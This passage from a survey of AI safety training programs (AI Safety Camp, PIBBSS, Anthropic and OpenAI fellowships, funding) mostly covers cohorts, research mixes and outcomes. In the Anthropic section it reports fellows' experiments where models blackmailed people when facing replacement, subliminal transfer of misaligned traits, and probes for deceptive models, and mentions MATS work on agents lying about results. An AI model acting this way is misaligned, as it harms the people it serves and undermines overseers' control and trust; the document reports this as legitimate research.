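Several alumni defended the camp. One, who worked on interpretability at the safety organisation Apollo Research and had donated €5,000 to the camp, thought that four of the six people on Apollo's interpretability team had attended a camp. This donor had seen Ellen post strange technical material during the 2022 edition but still thought the program was excellent. The critic found the donor's account "pretty reassuring". Another alumnus considered the camp less valuable than MATS, with weaker projects, but guessed that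 it was about 50 times cheaper.

The two sides disagreed about the quality of the newer leads. Most of the alumni had attended before the changes that worried Habryka, so their good memories of the camp couldn't settle the question. The donor's own edition had established mentors, while later ones relied on open proposals. After a brief look at the new projects, the donor was surprised to find them no worse on average.

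### The Arb Research assessment

The organisers supported their appeal with an early result from an assessment they had commissioned for $10,000. Sam Holton and Misha Yagudin of Arb Research, a consultancy, tried to estimate how many people became AI safety researchers because of the camp. They surveyed participants from every camp, and 24 of them, about 10%, replied. They also traced the careers of 101 people from the fourth, fifth and sixth camps, which were all online.

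Of those 101 people, 21 first published on AI or AI safety after the camp, not counting their camp project or anything that followed from it. Holton and Yagudin then removed those with previous research experience in AI or a related field, which left eight people (7.9%) whose careers the camp might plausibly have changed. Four of the 24 survey respondents said the camp had been pivotal to their starting alignment research. If it had not been pivotal for anyone who didn't reply, the rate would be 1.6%.

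Holton and Yagudin settled on 5% to 10%, with 70% confidence. They assumed the camp would have about 100 participants a year and cost $60,000 to $300,000 to run, so each new researcher would cost $6,000 to $60,000. The organisers quoted the middle of this range, $12,000 to $30,000. For comparison, a year's grant from the Long-Term Future Fund for someone learning to do safety research averaged $53,000.

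The camp looks like good value on these figures, but the study has no comparison group. People who apply to an AI safety program are already interested in the subject, so some of the eight would probably have published without the camp. Arb's two directors were alumni of the camp. Holton, who led the investigation, had no such connection, but the directors and the camp's organisers could comment on the draft.

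The choice of editions matters more for the research mix, because all three came before the camp had a stop-or-pause category. The estimate therefore doesn't show how well the later mix works. Counting publications would also miss the results of many newer projects. A participant who went on to run a campaign full-time would be a success for Ellen's stream but wouldn't count as a new researcher. Holton and Yagudin didn't try to judge the quality of the research, which Habryka had doubted.

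In a comment on the assessment, MATS said that the two programs do different jobs. MATS mostly speeds up people who would have entered the field anyway, and it has admitted several researchers who first went to the camp. It also pointed out that some of its alumni credited the camp with teaching them to lead research. The field is short of people who can do this, so it may be one of the camp's more important effects, but Holton and Yagudin didn't measure it.

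### How the camp continued

The appeal raised just enough to pay Linsefors and Ellen for one more edition, according to AI Safety Camp's *AISC9 has ended and there will be an AISC10* (2024). By April the ninth camp had 159 participants, the most so far, and the smallest staff. The tenth kept the same format and had some money for stipends, which AI Safety Camp paid first to research leads and then to team members in low-income countries.

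The camp was short of money again within a year. In January 2025 the organisers published another appeal, titled *We don't want to post again "This might be the last AI Safety Camp"*. One commenter had heard from many people close to the camp that it had got worse. An alumnus of the 2022 edition hadn't heard this, and was more worried about how the camp would manage without Linsefors.

One reader of the funding case, who had been told that the camp's scope was far too broad, suggested letting donors fund only technical research or only advocacy. The reply was that organisers spent more than half their time on logistics that every project needed, and that separate funds could cause conflict within the camp. Donors therefore had to support the whole mix or none of it, so a funder who disliked one category could threaten the camp's survival but couldn't easily move money from that category to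 another.

In their fundraising appeal for the twelfth edition, the organisers said they were considering incubating projects in neglected areas, particularly slowing AI development. They also planned to examine the assumptions behind research proposals more rigorously, which would make the screening less permissive than under Linsefors. They published the 2026 projects in early November 2025 but don't seem to have published a list for 2027 yet.

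## PIBBSS: recruiting from biology, physics, philosophy and the social sciences

PIBBSS (Principles of Intelligent Behavior in Biological and Social Systems) looks for people with unusual training and helps them find a project, whereas AI Safety Camp gets unusual projects by letting people propose them. Nora Ammann and a colleague known as TJ founded PIBBSS in 2021 on the idea that researchers who study biological and social systems already know things that could help make AI safe. A neuroscientist, for example, knows something about how brains represent the world, and an economist knows how people behave under different incentives. These researchers may not know which AI safety problems their knowledge applies to, so PIBBSS pairs them with mentors from the field. Dušan Nešić has run its operations since autumn 2022.

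Fellows can therefore change their research area without changing discipline. Nora and Dusan's *Retrospective* describes two projects from the 2023 fellowship that show this. Matthew Lutz, who had studied the collective behaviour of predatory army ants, ran experiments on whether groups of language models develop abilities that a single, more powerful model lacks. Language models were a new subject for Lutz, but a biologist might ask much the same question about an ant colony. Gabriel Weil, an assistant professor of law who still teaches the subject, worked out how tort law, which makes people pay for the harm they cause, could give AI companies a reason to avoid catastrophes.

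### The 2022 cohort

The first fellowship lasted 12 weeks and had 20 fellows and 14 mentors. PIBBSS counted about five fellows from philosophy, four from physics and complex systems, four from neuroscience and cognitive science, three from biology, two from economics, and one each from chemistry and computational social science. Most fellows had graduate-level research experience, but many knew little or nothing about AI risk, so they spent six weeks in a reading group before they started.

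PIBBSS sorted their work into six areas:

| Area | Fellows (approximate) | Projects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent foundations | 5 | 4 |
| Alignment of complex systems | 4 | 3 |
| Digital minds and brain-inspired alignment | 2 | 2 |
| Foundations of prosaic alignment | 5 | 5 |
| Ethics of machine learning | 2 | 2 |
| Experimental and applied prosaic alignment | 2 | 2 |

A quarter of the fellows worked on agent foundations, close to the share of MATS mentors who did so the following winter. But PIBBSS classed only two projects as experimental, while nearly all the papers from that MATS cohort reported experiments.

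Projects in the first three areas made progress most consistently, and about half of them gained momentum. PIBBSS thinks this was because the fellows and mentors shared a vocabulary. Decision theorists and agent foundations researchers are often interested in the same questions, so fellows needed only a little guidance towards the versions that matter for AI. PIBBSS acknowledged the drawback that answers to such questions mostly help indirectly, by making it easier to foresee what AI systems will do.

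Fellows had more trouble with the foundations of prosaic alignment. A biologist who wants to apply evolutionary theory to a neural network first has to decide what in the network's training corresponds to an organism or to natural selection, and nobody had a good account of this. Mentors were less enthusiastic about these projects afterwards. The projects that succeeded tended to be by fellows who already knew some machine learning. PIBBSS had taught the cohort some information theory and the theory of reinforcement learning (training by reward), but admitted it hadn't taught enough technical machine learning for these projects.

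PIBBSS planned to teach more, including interpretability, and to give more weight to machine learning experience when fellows wanted to work on prosaic projects. This was a sensible response, but it gave a program for outsiders a reason to prefer people who were already partly in the field.

Fellows also published less than PIBBSS had hoped, partly because academics tended to save their ideas for papers instead of posting them on forums. PIBBSS told a reader that its retrospective didn't link to the research because much of it was still unpublished. The program had also attracted few people from legal and political theory or institutional economics. Fellows with little research experience had struggled, and PIBBSS became less willing to admit people without graduate-level experience.

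Of the ten mentors who answered a survey, six considered the fellowship a better use of their time than the alternative, and two considered it equally good. The organisers thought that at least 6 to 10 of the 20 fellows had made interesting progress.

### The 2023 cohort

In 2023 PIBBSS had 18 fellows and 11 mentors. The typical fellow was a postdoc or near the end of a PhD, and average research experience had risen by about three years. Most mentors took one fellow. A few fellows had no mentor, which PIBBSS allowed only if it was excited about the proposal and had evidence that the fellow could work independently. This exception can affect the research mix because fellows without mentors can study topics that no available mentor works on.

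To get more finished work, the organisers asked each fellow for three reports and ended the program with a public symposium. They also brought everyone to Prague for the second half. Nora and Dusan thought the research was considerably better than the year before. The mentors' comments they quote are all favourable, but they don't give ratings. One mentor said a fellow had taught them a new theorem about when agents would choose to keep their own way of making decisions. These comments are weaker evidence than the 2022 survey because the organisers selected them, though the one about the theorem does describe a specific result.

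Ammann and Nešić report few problems, but they do say that most projects drew on natural systems and few on social ones. They still believed there were valuable lessons to learn from social systems, but they had found it easier to make contacts in neuroscience, dynamical systems, natural philosophy and evolutionary theory. The gap in legal and political theory that PIBBSS had noticed in 2022 therefore remained, although Weil's paper on tort law became one of PIBBSS's best-known results.

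### More interpretability in 2024

The third fellowship moved to London, where fellows shared an office with other AI safety researchers for the full three months. PIBBSS names 12 fellows but doesn't state the size of the cohort. Those 12 are probably all of them, since they would bring the three-year total to 50, and PIBBSS wrote in its next call for applicants that it had supported around 50 people.

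The fellows were more senior again, on average. Yevgeny Liokumovich was an assistant professor of mathematics at the University of Toronto. Matthew Clarke came from biomedical research and Agustín Martinez Suñé from computer science. Shaun Raviv used the fellowship to prepare to explain AI safety to the public as a journalist.

The table sorts the fellows of 2023 and 2024 by research area. The placements are judgements based on the project descriptions.

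| Area | 2023 (18 fellows) | 2024 (12 fellows) |
|---|---|---|
| Theory of agents and minds | 8 | 3 |
| Interpretability and how networks learn | 2 | 5 |
| Behaviour of language models, alone or in groups | 4 | 1 |
| Law, governance and misuse | 2 | 0 |
| Other | 2 | 3 |

The share of fellows working on interpretability or how networks learn rose from 11% to 42%. The cohorts are small, and chance alone would produce a rise this large about one time in fifteen. The category is also broad, and includes Liokumovich's work on singular learning theory, which uses geometry to explain how models learn and generalise, and Wesley Erickson's work on the effect of random noise during training. Without such projects, the share would have risen from one fellow in 18 to three in 12.

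Some of the year's best results were in this area. Clarke found that the features sparse autoencoders identify in a model's internal activity don't appear together at the rates expected if they were independent, and that a few combinations occur far more often than the rest. This matters because researchers often interpret features one at a time. One mentor called a fellow's work "a 70th percentile paper in mech interp", which is modest praise but a good result for three months' work.

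Six of eight mentors rated the outcome of their projects at 7 out of 10 or higher, and eight of nine thought they would probably mentor again. PIBBSS also reported that projects engaged more with present-day machine learning than in 2023, and that more of them were close to publication. It wanted to improve several things, including technical support for experiments, help for fellows after the program, and the cohesion of the cohort. It also regretted cutting the closing retreat to save money.

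PIBBSS also planned to restore the variety of research directions, which it described as the program's usual strength. It didn't say which directions had been missing. Law and governance are the obvious gap, since two fellows had worked on them in 2023 and none did in 2024. Aron Vallinder's project on how cooperation evolves among language models was the only one clearly based on the study of societies.

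### Was PIBBSS becoming more like MATS?

The 2024 fellows' mix of research areas was similar to that of a MATS cohort. 42% of them worked on interpretability and learning, compared with 44% on interpretability at MATS the previous winter and a MATS target of 35% for that summer. PIBBSS was moving towards interpretability just as MATS began to reduce its share.

Ryan Kidd of MATS saw the same danger. Kidd made a personal grant to PIBBSS and, in a comment on its funding proposal, wrote that the organization seemed to be turning from speculative basic research to more mainstream interpretability. Kidd thought this would be a mistake because the field needed a home for "weird ideas". Kidd considered MATS poorly suited to that role because it chose fellows to fit its mentors' preferences, not for their own research ideas, and because its program was too short to develop people who connect theory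 with experiments and start new lines of research.

The change was partly deliberate. In the second half of 2023, the organisers began to favour more concrete research directions that they believed in. In January 2024 they took on their first affiliates, researchers who stay for about six months or longer. PIBBSS told donors that it now focused on building a science of AI "from the bottom up", by which it meant understanding trained systems well enough to predict their behaviour confidently and precisely. Much of that work is bound to be interpretability research.

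But PIBBSS thought researchers in mechanistic interpretability relied too much on labelling features by what they seemed to mean, and didn't try hard enough to rule out coincidence. It wanted to use theory from other sciences. Adam Shai, an affiliate with over a decade of experience in neuroscience, helped bring in computational mechanics, a theory from physics about what a system must keep track of to predict what comes next. Shai and Paul Riechers now supervise research at MATS that builds on this theory to study how networks represent beliefs.

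Nischal Mainali, who applied methods from neuroscience to language models as a PIBBSS fellow in 2023, is a mentor in MATS's Theory track. The programs therefore resemble each other partly because MATS has taken up work that PIBBSS had supported.

Kidd's worry still seems justified for the 2024 fellowship. PIBBSS's cohort of 12 was still varied, including a mathematician, a biomedical scientist and a journalist, but its projects covered a narrower range than those of 2023. One likely reason is that interpretability can use many kinds of expertise. A geometer can study the shape of a model's internal activity, and a biologist can look for patterns in its features. It is harder to see where a legal theorist would fit. The emphasis on machine-learning experience after 2022 probably also narrowed the range of projects.

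### Did the fellows stay?

Before the first fellowship, sceptics doubted that people from such distant fields would commit to AI safety long-term. When the 2022 program ended, PIBBSS had seen nothing to confirm this doubt but thought it was too early to tell. It estimated that 11 to 15 of the 20 fellows had gained significant exposure to AI safety, and expected only some of them to continue. A year later, Ammann and Nešić were pleasantly surprised by how many of the new cohort seemed committed. Some had joined AI safety organisations or other fellowships, and others had become PIBBSS affiliates.

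In its call for the Cape Town fellowship, PIBBSS advertised more than 73 alumni who had gone on to roles in government, AI safety labs, academia and independent research. This is probably a count of nearly everyone who had finished the program, so it is weak evidence that fellows stayed in AI safety. The first three cohorts had about 50 fellows, and another 20 or so in 2025 would bring the total to roughly 70. The list of roles is also broad enough to include a biologist who went straight back to biology.

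Individual careers are better evidence. At least four of the 18 fellows from 2023 (22%) were working on AI safety two or more years later. Mainali was a mentor at MATS, and Tom Ringstrom was a MATS fellow in summer 2025. According to the home page of Principles of Intelligence, as PIBBSS is now called, Weil is a senior fellow at the Institute for Law & AI, and Eleni Angelou won a winter 2026 fellowship at GovAI, the governance research organisation. The true share may be higher, because this count includes only people who appear in later material from the two programs.

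There are examples from other years too. Jan Kirchner moved from neuroscience into alignment through the fellowship, mentored Mainali in 2023 and now works at Anthropic. Martinez Suñé became a postdoctoral researcher at Oxford after the 2024 program. Principles of Intelligence features its most successful alumni on its home page, so we can't tell from these cases how many people left. But several people from distant fields stayed for years, so the strongest form of the doubt was wrong.

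It is also hard to say what counts as staying for this program. Daniel Herrmann, a fellow in 2022, is now an assistant professor of philosophy at the University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill and says the fellowship still influences his work. Liokumovich kept his post in Toronto and planned to direct his own students towards problems in AI safety. A count of people employed by AI safety organisations would miss both, though they are close to what the founders had in mind. A professor who stays in academia can bring in students for many years. Such cases will probably become more common as fellows become more senior.

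### Cooperative AI and mathematics in 2025 and 2026

PIBBSS moved towards a more varied mix in January 2025, when it added a cooperative AI track to that summer's fellowship. The track suited the people PIBBSS had found hardest to place, because economists, political theorists and evolutionary biologists have long studied cooperation. Funding may also have been a reason, since PIBBSS had said it would look for money for specific research directions, and the Cooperative AI Foundation is one of its funders. Open Philanthropy supported the 2025 fellowship as a whole, and Good Ventures' *PIBBSS — AI Safety Summer Fellowship (2025)* (2025) lists its grants of $1.7 million.

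Most of the organisation's other new programs were for mathematicians and physicists. By early 2026 it had changed its name to Principles of Intelligence, dropping the reference to biological and social systems, although the fellowship is still called PIBBSS.

In January and February 2026, PIBBSS held a six-week residency in London with Iliad, an umbrella organisation for applied mathematics in AI alignment. They wanted people with a PhD or similar research experience in mathematics, theoretical physics or theoretical computer science. Residents received $6,000 to $15,000, depending on seniority. Each was to work with a mentor on a research proposal, which Iliad would help them submit to funders, so that some could start their own research groups.

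The call suggested 35 topics and marked 20 of them as more developed. About 14 of the 35 dealt with prediction, learning and the structure of networks, and 13 of those were among the more developed ones. Another 11 or so dealt with agents, including how they should form beliefs and whether they can trust their successors, but only two of those were among the more developed. Mathematicians could therefore work on agent foundations at the residency, but they would more often have had to start from scratch. A resident who wanted to join an existing team would usually have worked closer to interpretability or learning theory.

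The residency was a pilot. Iliad's *Announcement* describes the two programs that grew out of it, the month-long Iliad Intensive course and the three-month Iliad Fellowship, which Principles of Intelligence helped run in summer 2026. The autumn programs described in Iliad's *Announcing* select applicants by estimated mathematical strength. Iliad then added three more fellowship cohorts to start before the end of the year because it expects powerful AI soon and wants to bring people into the field quickly.

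Principles of Intelligence advertised two-year postdocs at the Fields Institute, a mathematics centre in Toronto, for people who wanted a longer position. The postdocs work on mathematical foundations for interpretability, including methods from physics for describing a system at different scales. They earn 70,000 to 90,000 Canadian dollars a year.

The organisation also started doing more research itself. In July 2026 it launched PIRAMID, a division that applies statistical physics to interpretability. Physicists can describe a gas by its temperature and pressure without tracking every molecule, and PIRAMID's researchers hope to find similar summaries for neural networks. According to Principles of Intelligence's *Introducing PIRAMID*, one team develops theories of how networks learn structure, another builds tools to find it, and a third creates artificial datasets whose structure is known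 in advance. If a tool reports a feature that nobody put into the data, the researchers can tell that its explanation is plausible but wrong. This check directly addresses PIBBSS's earlier criticism of mechanistic interpretability.

Several of PIRAMID's leaders came from the affiliate program, so a program that began in 2024 to support individual researchers ended up giving the organisation its own research agenda. PIRAMID describes itself as a small team that hopes to expand. The organisation had also built contacts in physics through workshops. Principles of Intelligence's *Statistical Physics for Ambitious Interpretability* summarises the second workshop on statistical physics and AI safety, held in April 2026.

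The fellowship continued to recruit from other disciplines. The call for the summer 2026 cohort in London listed neuroscience, evolutionary biology, dynamical systems, economics and political theory. The call for Cape Town, the first winter cohort, listed mathematics first but also included ecology, linguistics, media studies and the humanities. That is a wider range than in the 2025 call.

The organisers do not always attract the people these calls are aimed at. They also wanted legal and political theorists in 2022, but few applied. The projects may also be more technical than the list of fields suggests. When Principles of Intelligence advertised for a manager to oversee both the Iliad and PIBBSS fellowships in 2026, it asked for enough knowledge of machine learning and mathematics to supervise the fellows.

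The fellowship has at least become large enough to recruit from other disciplines as well as from mathematics and physics. Its two cohorts in 2026 had room for about 20 fellows each, or about 40 in total, more than three times as many as in 2024. If mathematicians and physicists took half of those places, there would still be more places for researchers from other disciplines than there were fellows in 2024.

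## The Anthropic Fellows Program and other company fellowships

Anthropic pays for its fellowship, supplies nearly all the mentors and sets the research priorities. At MATS and PIBBSS, donors, advisors and mentors from many organisations share these roles. The research mix of the Anthropic Fellows Program therefore depends mostly on what one company's safety researchers want to find out.

### From a pilot to more than 200 fellows

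Anthropic announced the Fellows Program in December 2024, after completing about a dozen projects with outside collaborators in the previous year. It designed the pilot mainly for mid-career technical professionals who wanted to move into AI safety, and hoped each of the 10 to 15 fellows would finish a paper as first or joint first author. Matching with mentors was due to begin in March 2025.

Anthropic says more than 200 people had taken part in its Fellows Program by autumn 2026, slightly more than the 185 fellows in MATS's summer 2025 and winter 2026 cohorts combined. Anthropic doesn't seem to have published the size of each cohort or the number of fellows in each research area, so outsiders can't calculate the program's research mix as they can for MATS.

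Fellows are not Anthropic employees. The company gives them a stipend, a mentor and about $15,000 a month for computing. Constellation, the Berkeley office that runs the Astra Fellowship, has handled applications. Anthropic set the stipend at $3,850 a week for the May and July 2026 cohorts and offers $4,615 a week to economics and policy fellows starting in January 2027. The higher rate is about $20,000 a month, more than three times what MATS will pay that winter.

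Mentors pitch project ideas, and each fellow chooses one and shapes it with the mentor. The choice is limited to questions that Anthropic's researchers already want answered. PIBBSS has occasionally let a fellow with a good proposal work without a mentor, but Anthropic advertises no such exception.

### Did the research areas change?

The 2024 announcement gave three examples of research areas: adversarial robustness (keeping a model safe when people try to trick it), dangerous-capability evaluations, and scalable oversight. Anthropic's 2026 list keeps scalable oversight and groups adversarial robustness with control. It adds mechanistic interpretability, model organisms, security, and model welfare, which deals with whether AI systems have interests that matter morally.

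The change is smaller than it looks. In footnotes to the 2024 announcement, Anthropic also listed earlier papers as examples for fellows' projects. Two were on interpretability, including one on simple probes that detect when a model trained to deceive is about to misbehave. Three were related to welfare, including one on whether language models would give up points in a game to avoid a penalty described as pain. Others were on model organisms. Security is the only area on the 2026 list that had no group of papers in 2024. Dangerous-capability evaluations are no longer listed as a separate area, but some security fellows do much the same work. Winnie Xiao and Cole Killian, for example, helped develop AI agents that found vulnerabilities worth $4.6 million in smart contracts, programs that hold and move money on a blockchain.

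Fellows' other projects were also experiments on language models. In one, fellows put 16 leading models in simulated companies where they could send emails and read confidential information. Models from several developers resorted to harmful acts such as blackmail when they faced replacement or their goals conflicted with the company's. Alex Cloud, Minh Le and their colleagues studied what they called subliminal learning. They trained a "student" model on number sequences generated by a "teacher" model with a preference for owls, and the student developed the same preference. Misaligned behaviour could spread in the same way, even after careful filtering of the data, but only if both models had started from the same base model. In interpretability, Michael Hanna and Mateusz Piotrowski released tools for tracing some of the internal steps a model takes towards an answer.

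None of the areas is theoretical. Anthropic describes the fellows' questions as empirical, and agent foundations appears on neither list. A program this large can change the field's research mix even if no other program changes. If about 5% of the 185 MATS fellows worked on agent foundations and no Anthropic fellow did, those working on it would make up between 2% and 3% of the two groups combined.

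### The same mentors at MATS

Anthropic's researchers also supervise fellows at MATS, and their stream there gives the best available clue to what they want to work on. MATS's *Anthropic* names 11 mentors, and nine of them were also on Anthropic's list of potential mentors for its own fellows in 2026. A tenth, Jack Lindsey, wasn't on that list but had mentored Hanna and Piotrowski. MATS labels each mentor with one or more research themes:

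| Theme | Mentors, out of 11 |
|---|---|
| Misalignment science | 10 |
| AI control and monitoring | 9 |
| Evaluations of capabilities and tendencies | 5 |
| Adversarial robustness and safeguards | 5 |
| Interpretability | 3 |
| AI welfare | 2 |
| Alignment training methods | 2 |
| Systems security | 1 |

These are mentors' interests, not shares of fellows, and a mentor who works on five topics may pitch projects on only one. Still, they suggest that most of the group's work is about how models come to misbehave and how to detect it. A minority of the mentors are interested in interpretability, although Anthropic is one of the best-known places to do it.

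The two programs also choose projects in much the same way, although fellows in the MATS stream can pitch their own ideas. The stream looks for people who can run many experiments quickly. According to MATS, its fellows often get funding and mentorship to finish their projects afterwards, and many then take jobs at Anthropic, OpenAI or the nonprofit Redwood Research.

An applicant who wants to work with Ethan Perez or Samuel Marks can apply to either MATS or the Anthropic Fellows Program. The programs differ mainly in who pays, who runs admissions and who else is in the cohort. At MATS, fellows with Anthropic mentors train alongside people working on biosecurity or the theory of agents.

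The overlap between MATS and Anthropic's programs goes back several years. Nina Panickssery was a MATS fellow under Evan Hubinger in summer 2023 and by early 2026 was a potential mentor for Anthropic's fellows. Hubinger's stream, which started by rewriting theoretical essays, thus helped train a potential mentor for a program that includes no theory. Hubinger, MATS's first mentor, is also a potential mentor for a residency that Anthropic advertised in autumn 2026.

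### Five tracks, and which of them are safety research

The program covered only safety and security when Anthropic took applications for the May and July 2026 cohorts. It had five workstreams by the time it was recruiting for the autumn, according to Built In's *This Anthropic Fellowship Offers $3,850 a Week*. A notice for University of Southern California engineering students, *Apply Today Anthropic Fellows Program* (USC Viterbi, 2026), lists them as AI safety, AI security, machine-learning systems and performance, reinforcement learning, and the Anthropic Institute fellows, who work on economics and policy.

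The first two are clearly safety research, at least where security means preventing the misuse of AI. Economics and policy is partly governance, which would include research on how to regulate AI companies but probably not research on how AI affects wages. Reinforcement learning may or may not be safety research, because developers use it to make models more capable as well as better behaved. Machine-learning systems and performance, going by its name, is about making models faster or cheaper to train and run, which helps safety researchers only as much as it helps anyone else who trains models.

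Anthropic also changed how it describes the program's purpose. In the advertisement for the May and July cohorts, it said the program aimed to accelerate AI safety research and foster research talent. In the later economics and policy advertisement, it left out safety and described the aim as fostering AI research and engineering talent. It also asked for a "project" instead of an "empirical project", which could leave room for legal or conceptual work. On its alignment blog, Anthropic still describes the program as an AI safety research program. It's unclear whether the total of more than 200 includes fellows from the newer tracks, so the number of safety fellows could be lower.

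### Who can get in

Applicants to the Anthropic Fellows Program don't need a PhD, published papers or any machine-learning experience. The main technical requirement is strong Python, the language researchers use for most machine-learning code. The rules have loosened since the pilot, when Anthropic listed previous research experience as a sign of research potential and wanted people who could code quickly. The successful fellows Anthropic mentions came from quantitative fields.

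These rules admit a physicist who has never trained a neural network but would exclude a philosopher or lawyer who can't program. A biologist could get in as a programmer, though the safety track doesn't call for knowledge of biology. The track also has no obvious place for a mathematician who wants to prove theorems about agents, even one who programs well in Python.

Competition may make the unwritten requirements stricter. cleverhack's *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* (2026), a directory of training programs, repeats an estimate from May 2026 that Anthropic accepted about 1.6% of more than 2,000 applicants. The figure is second-hand, but if it is roughly right, Anthropic could fill every place with people who had the qualifications it called optional, such as experience with language models and empirical machine-learning research. Anthropic doesn't appear to have published acceptance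 rates by training background, which would show how many applicants from other fields get in.

Since autumn 2026, Anthropic has offered two other routes for people from different fields. One is a residency that gives professors in quantitative subjects, technical founders and senior engineers time to teach themselves machine learning. It lasts six weeks to six months, with pay equivalent to $350,000 to $500,000 a year. Before the Fellows Program existed, Anthropic advertised a residency for which it also preferred applicants with expertise in another technical discipline, but it expected them to understand basic deep learning already. The new residency doesn't require a background in machine learning, though residents still work on problems outlined by Anthropic's researchers.

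The other route is for people from disciplines that the Python requirement tends to keep out. Anthropic's *Conceptual Reasoning Fellow* invites people with a PhD or similar research experience in philosophy, cognitive science, economics, policy or law to spend four months at the company from January 2027, for $100,000 to $167,000. A philosopher there might write hard ethical problems to test how well Claude reasons, or build tasks for training it. This is quite different from the work at PIBBSS, a similar-looking program where a philosopher might use ideas about rational choice to study what an advanced AI system would do. Some of the work at Anthropic could help safety, because a model that reasons well about questions without checkable answers might make a better alignment research assistant. But the main aim is to evaluate, improve and use Claude in the fellows' own fields, so most of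 them probably shouldn't count as safety fellows.

### How many published, and how many stayed

Anthropic's figures on outcomes seem to fall over time, but the later ones count different things.

| When Anthropic gave the figure | Outcome | People counted |
|---|---|---|
| For applications due January 2026 | Over 80% produced papers | "Previous cohorts" |
| For applications due January 2026 | Over 40% received a full-time offer | "Previous cohorts" |
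| Autumn 2026 | Over 65% had published work | All fellows since early 2025 |
| Autumn 2026 | Over 35% had joined Anthropic | Fellows from past cohorts |

The 80% figure probably describes only the first cohort. Built In attributes it to that cohort, and Anthropic later wrote that it came from "one of our earlier cohorts". If the pilot filled its 10 to 15 places, passing 80% would have taken only 9 to 13 people, while 65% of more than 200 fellows is at least 130. The larger group probably included fellows who were still working on their projects, and a paper written but not yet released would count as produced but not as published. The difference is therefore poor evidence that later fellows did worse.

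The hiring figures are also compatible with no change. If 40% of fellows get an offer and some turn it down, 35% might well join. Both figures are high for a program that doesn't promise a job. They don't show how much the fellowship contributed, because people who get through such a selective process would often have found good research jobs anyway.

Hiring is part of the program's design. Anthropic listed interest in a full-time role at the company among the signs that an applicant might be a good fit. A four-month project with a future colleague is also a much better test of a researcher than an interview. Most past fellows still went elsewhere. Anthropic says it has helped many of them find full-time safety work at other organisations, but it doesn't give a number.

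### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

In April 2026, OpenAI announced a similar program, the OpenAI Safety Fellowship, as a pilot running from September 14, 2026 to February 5, 2027 (OpenAI, 2026). The first fellows are about halfway through. OpenAI provides mentors, a stipend and computing support. Fellows can work remotely or at Constellation, where some of Anthropic's fellows also work, and each must produce something substantial, such as a paper, benchmark or dataset.

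The priorities of OpenAI's fellowship include safety evaluation, robustness, the oversight of AI agents and serious misuse, which are close to Anthropic's priorities, as well as ethics and privacy-protecting methods. OpenAI welcomes people from social science and human-computer interaction (the study of how people use technology), as well as from computer science and cybersecurity. On paper, this is a wider range of backgrounds than Anthropic's safety track accepts. But OpenAI is especially interested in empirical and technically strong work, and it hasn't said whom it chose, so the range of backgrounds in the cohort is unknown.

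Google DeepMind doesn't seem to run a safety fellowship of its own, but its staff supervise fellows at MATS. MATS's page *Google DeepMind* describes a London stream whose mentors include Victoria Krakovna, who first signed up to mentor at MATS in winter 2022-23. Possible projects include finding out why agents lie about their results and testing whether different kinds of training make a model's chain of thought harder to read. These are also experiments on language models, and many would fit Anthropic's list.

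### Should fellowships train people for company safety teams?

Neel Nanda, who works at Google DeepMind and admitted to being biased, argued for company safety teams in the 2024 discussion of MATS's research mix. Nanda said that whichever company builds AGI needs a world-class alignment team, that some alignment research requires direct access to the most advanced models, and that beginners can learn engineering better on these teams than in most other places. One fellow's project supports the first point. The fellow developed a way to block whole classes of jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safety training) after seeing only a few examples, and Anthropic made it a key part of the safeguards on its riskier models. A researcher outside the company could have invented the method but would have had a harder time getting it adopted.

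The argument about access is weaker for the fellowships themselves. Anthropic's fellows mainly use open-source models and the same access to Claude that any developer can buy, and OpenAI's fellows can't use its internal systems. They do get close contact with people who know those systems, plus a large computing budget. Direct access mostly comes later, for fellows the companies hire. The Conceptual Reasoning fellows are an exception, since they will use Anthropic's internal evaluation tools.

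Akash, the policy researcher, had objected that AI companies could hire good people without MATS's help. That objection is weaker when the company pays for the training. But a company that pays its fellows far more than MATS does can attract people who would otherwise have joined a nonprofit or gone into government, and smaller programs can't easily match that pay.

Critics also worry about motives. In winter 2023-24, MATS asked mentors to rate how strongly each fellow was motivated by reducing the risks of AI. Of the fellows who scored 5 out of 10 or lower, 63% had a mentor at a leading AI company, compared with 27% of those who scored higher. Ryan Kidd of MATS thought that company mentors probably judged more strictly and also had more fellows with weak motivation. A critic found the second explanation much more likely. It's impossible to tell from the ratings, because each mentor rated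 only their own fellows. Even among fellows with company mentors, 78% scored 6 or higher.

Surveys and career data suggest that few trainees move from safety into making models more capable, which would be a more serious problem if it were common. In 2024, 3.7% of the MATS alumni who answered a survey said they worked on capabilities. A later review of more than 600 people from nine fellowships estimated that about 4.5% worked at leading AI companies outside the safety teams. Neither figure covers Anthropic's fellows, and neither is much of a guide to a program that now has tracks in reinforcement learning and machine-learning systems, where some fellows may work on capabilities from the start.

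The effect on which questions people study is harder to measure. One MATS mentor thought most of the projects at a recent poster session were shallow, partly because fellows' careers benefit from results that others can easily judge. The mentor had begun choosing fellows who would be happy to spend the whole program thinking. A company fellowship that aims for a public result in four months gives people even less reason to spend the program thinking.

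Research on a company's priorities can still produce uncomfortable results, as the blackmail experiments show. But AI Safety Camp hosts projects every year on how to stop companies from building more powerful AI, and Anthropic's researchers are unlikely to propose one. Anthropic can reasonably decline to fund such work. The risk to the field is that company programs will grow so much faster than the others that few new researchers ever consider such questions.

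## Open Philanthropy's grants and the choice of mentors

Anthropic pays for its own fellows, but MATS, PIBBSS and AI Safety Camp rely on donors. MATS relies mostly on Open Philanthropy, which supported each of its first seven cohorts. According to MATS's *Financial Transparency*, the program received $20.9 million in cash donations in 2025. About 96% of it came from Open Philanthropy, which MATS lists under its later name, Coefficient Giving, or from Good Ventures, the foundation that pays for many of the grants Open Philanthropy recommends.

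PIBBSS and AI Safety Camp started with smaller funders. One was the Long-Term Future Fund, part of the grantmaker EA Funds, which made many small grants to individuals and new projects. In its report for late 2021, the fund described paying for the first PIBBSS fellowship. *April 2023* (Bergal, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) lists later grants to PIBBSS and MATS. By July 2022, AI Safety Camp had raised $600,000, nearly half of it from the Future Fund, a charitable fund backed by the cryptocurrency exchange FTX.

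The table lists the main grants. Most of their purposes come from short entries that the funders publish, such as Good Ventures' *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative — SERI MATS Program* and *MATS Research — MATS Program 6.0 + 7.0*.

| Date | Program | Funder | Amount | Stated purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2021 | MATS | Open Philanthropy | $195,000 | First cohort |
| April 2022 | MATS | Open Philanthropy | $1.01 million | Second cohort |
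| June 2022 | MATS | Long-Term Future Fund | $316,000 | Pairing promising researchers with mentors |
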